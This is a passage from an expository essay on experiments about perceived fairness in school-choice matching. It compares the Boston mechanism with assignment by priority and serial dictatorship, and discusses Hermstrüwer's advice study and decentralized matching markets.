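|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By priority | €12 | €10 | €8 | €8 | €6 each | €4 each |
| Boston mechanism | €12 | €4 | €4 | €10 | €8 each | €6 each |

Both procedures pay the same eight amounts, but to different students. People who knew their role mostly voted for the procedure that paid them more. Of those whose lists the researchers had filled in, 88% voted for the assignment by priority, and 80% of those below them voted for the Boston mechanism.

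To separate fairness from self-interest, the researchers asked another 48 people to vote before learning their role, using Rawls's idea of a veil of ignorance. They could expect to earn €7.25 on average under either procedure. The computer then picked one person in each group, whose vote decided the procedure and cost that person 10 cents. Abstaining was free, so anyone who cared only about money should have abstained. But 46% voted for the Boston mechanism, 13% voted for the assignment by priority, and 42% abstained.

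Some of these voters may have expected to outsmart the others. König and colleagues think this explains little, because between 76% and 90% of the people who voted behind the veil correctly predicted each first choice they were asked about. But self-interest could matter in a simpler way, since the Boston mechanism pays more in five of the eight roles and less in only two, though the losses are larger. Someone who considered how likely they were to gain, but not how much, would have voted for it.

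Student 1 gets €12 either way, so people who knew they had this role could vote purely on principle, but ten of the twelve abstained. This also suggests that fairness wasn't the only motive behind the veil.

The second experiment removed self-interest by asking 96 spectators to choose the procedure for a group of strangers who would take part later. This time the students earned their priority by counting zeros for ten minutes, although they were free to browse the internet instead. Of the spectators, 44 (46%) voted for the Boston mechanism, 36 (38%) voted for the assignment by priority, and 16 (17%) abstained. The gap between the two procedures could easily be due to chance. The result shows that a large share of people will support the Boston mechanism with nothing to gain from it, but not that most people prefer it.

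Spectators don't seem to have voted for the Boston mechanism just because it helps more students than it hurts. The researchers varied which two students had to be honest. The mechanism helped five students when students 2 and 3 had to be honest, four when 3 and 4 did, and three when 4 and 5 did. It was least popular when it helped five, with 38% of the votes against 50% in the other two cases. Perhaps spectators minded more when students who had earned a high priority lost their places. But each case had only 32 spectators, so the difference may be due to chance.

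Support for assignment by priority rose from 13% in the first experiment to 38% in the second, but it isn't clear why, because two things had changed. Students earned their priority in the second experiment instead of getting it by lottery, and the voters were now spectators. The later version, *Fairness in Matching Markets* (König, Kübler and colleagues, 2023), separates these changes by using spectators throughout and basing priority on either merit or luck. Many spectators preferred the Boston mechanism even when priority depended on merit, and more did when it depended on luck. The alternative had support mainly when priority depended on merit, so earning it does seem to matter.

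In the 2023 version, the alternative to the Boston mechanism was serial dictatorship, which also works from students' lists. A wish to let students state their preferences therefore can't fully explain why people chose the Boston mechanism. The study does not seem to have been published in a journal. RePEc's *Renke Schmacker*, a list of one co-author's publications, includes it only as a working paper.

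### Does skill deserve a better school?

Spectators in the 2021 version explained their votes in writing. Those who chose the assignment by priority said that it rewarded merit, and that the Boston mechanism kept honest students from getting what they deserved. Those who chose the Boston mechanism said that people who did badly at counting zeros should get a second chance by making a smart choice. One pointed out that some people find such a task easier than others.

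The 2023 version found similar motives. People chose serial dictatorship because it prevented justified envy, not because it was strategy-proof. Those who chose the Boston mechanism believed that a good strategic choice itself creates an entitlement. People gave these explanations after voting, so some may be rationalisations.

The belief in entitlement is a direct reply to Payzant. If filling in the list is a contest of skill, a family that does it badly has lost fairly. But this reply doesn't fit the experiment very well, because the researchers filled in the lists for two of the students, who had no chance to show any skill. One supporter of the Boston mechanism still wrote that "the two randomly picked subjects are outperformed by those below".

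It fits real schools badly for a different reason, which is that a child can lose a place because of a mistake a parent made in filling in the list. People who admire a clever move in a game for €12 might also object if they knew that the winners had paid a consultant. On the other hand, the priorities that the Boston mechanism overrides aren't always deserved either, since some come from a lottery or from having an older sibling. Spectators supported the Boston mechanism more when priority depended on luck, which suggests that they took this into account.

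People don't approve of every rule that rewards strategy. Gantner and Kerschbamer's participants ranked averaging, which rewarded them for claiming the whole pot, below two other rules. Claiming everything takes no skill, whereas listing B first requires student 3 to work out what the others will do. People may accept an advantage from strategy only when they see it as an achievement.

### Telling people how to play

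Hermstrüwer had participants apply for places under either the Boston mechanism or deferred acceptance, then asked them about fairness. He told some only the rules, some only which strategy was best for them, and some both. Fairness ratings were no higher under deferred acceptance, although economists usually consider it the fairer rule. Under the Boston mechanism, people thought the outcome was fairer if they had received strategic advice, whether or not they had also been told the rules.

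Hermstrüwer writes in the abstract that the Boston mechanism "improves perceived fairness", but the more detailed account supports a narrower conclusion, that the mechanism seems fairer when the authority tells people how to use it.

The advice did not lead more people to choose the best strategy, so better play can't easily explain the higher ratings. People may trust an authority that admits its procedure rewards strategy. Or those who get the same advice as everyone else may feel they had a fair chance, and blame themselves if they waste it. Some participants in the snack study took a similar view of bad shares.

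If either explanation is right, a school district could make the Boston mechanism seem fairer by publishing advice that few parents manage to use. Payzant's objection would still apply, because families who strategised badly would still lose their places.

### Matching without a clearinghouse

The votes for the Boston mechanism are hard to interpret partly because the mechanism changes both who gets which place and what students can do. *An Experimental Study of Decentralized Matching* (Echenique, Robinson-Cortés and Yariv, 2023) shows that removing the central program can also change who gets what.

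They studied markets in which both sides have preferences, as when trainee doctors and hospitals choose each other. An assignment is stable if no trainee and hospital would both rather have each other than the partners they got. Several assignments can be stable at once. Suppose three trainees and three hospitals rank each other like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
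| Trainee 1 | Hospital X | Hospital Y | Hospital Z |
| Trainee 2 | Hospital Y | Hospital Z | Hospital X |
| Trainee 3 | Hospital Z | Hospital X | Hospital Y |
| Hospital X | Trainee 2 | Trainee 3 | Trainee 1 |
| Hospital Y | Trainee 3 | Trainee 1 | Trainee 2 |
| Hospital Z | Trainee 1 | Trainee 2 | Trainee 3 |

Giving every trainee their first choice gives every hospital its last, but the match is stable because no trainee wants to move. The reverse is also stable, and so is a compromise in which everyone gets their second choice. Deferred acceptance produces one of the two extremes, depending on whether trainees or hospitals make the offers.

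In the main experiment, eight people on each side could see what every possible pairing would pay. They made offers freely and could leave one partner for another until 30 seconds passed without a new offer. Of the 85 markets, 88% ended in a stable assignment, usually in under two minutes, and 80% ended in the compromise between the two extremes. The side that had more to lose by giving up its favourite assignment got that assignment more often, whereas deferred acceptance uses only people's rankings and ignores how strong their preferences are.

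Echenique and colleagues studied outcomes, not perceived fairness. If trainees rated a clearinghouse that gave them their first choices as fairer than a free market that gave them their second choices, they might simply prefer getting their first choices. Hospitals would probably rate the free market higher.

School places offer a way to avoid this problem. If König and colleagues had let all eight students write their own lists, and all eight had listed well, the Boston mechanism would have given each student the same place as the order of priority. Spectators who knew this and still considered the Boston mechanism fairer would be judging the procedure, not who got what.

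Serial dictatorship would also suit a direct test of Hosseini's question, because each student picks only once and gains nothing by picking strategically. Students would either pick schools in turn or have a program pick for them in the same order. In round robin, people who pick for themselves may do so strategically and end up with different shares.
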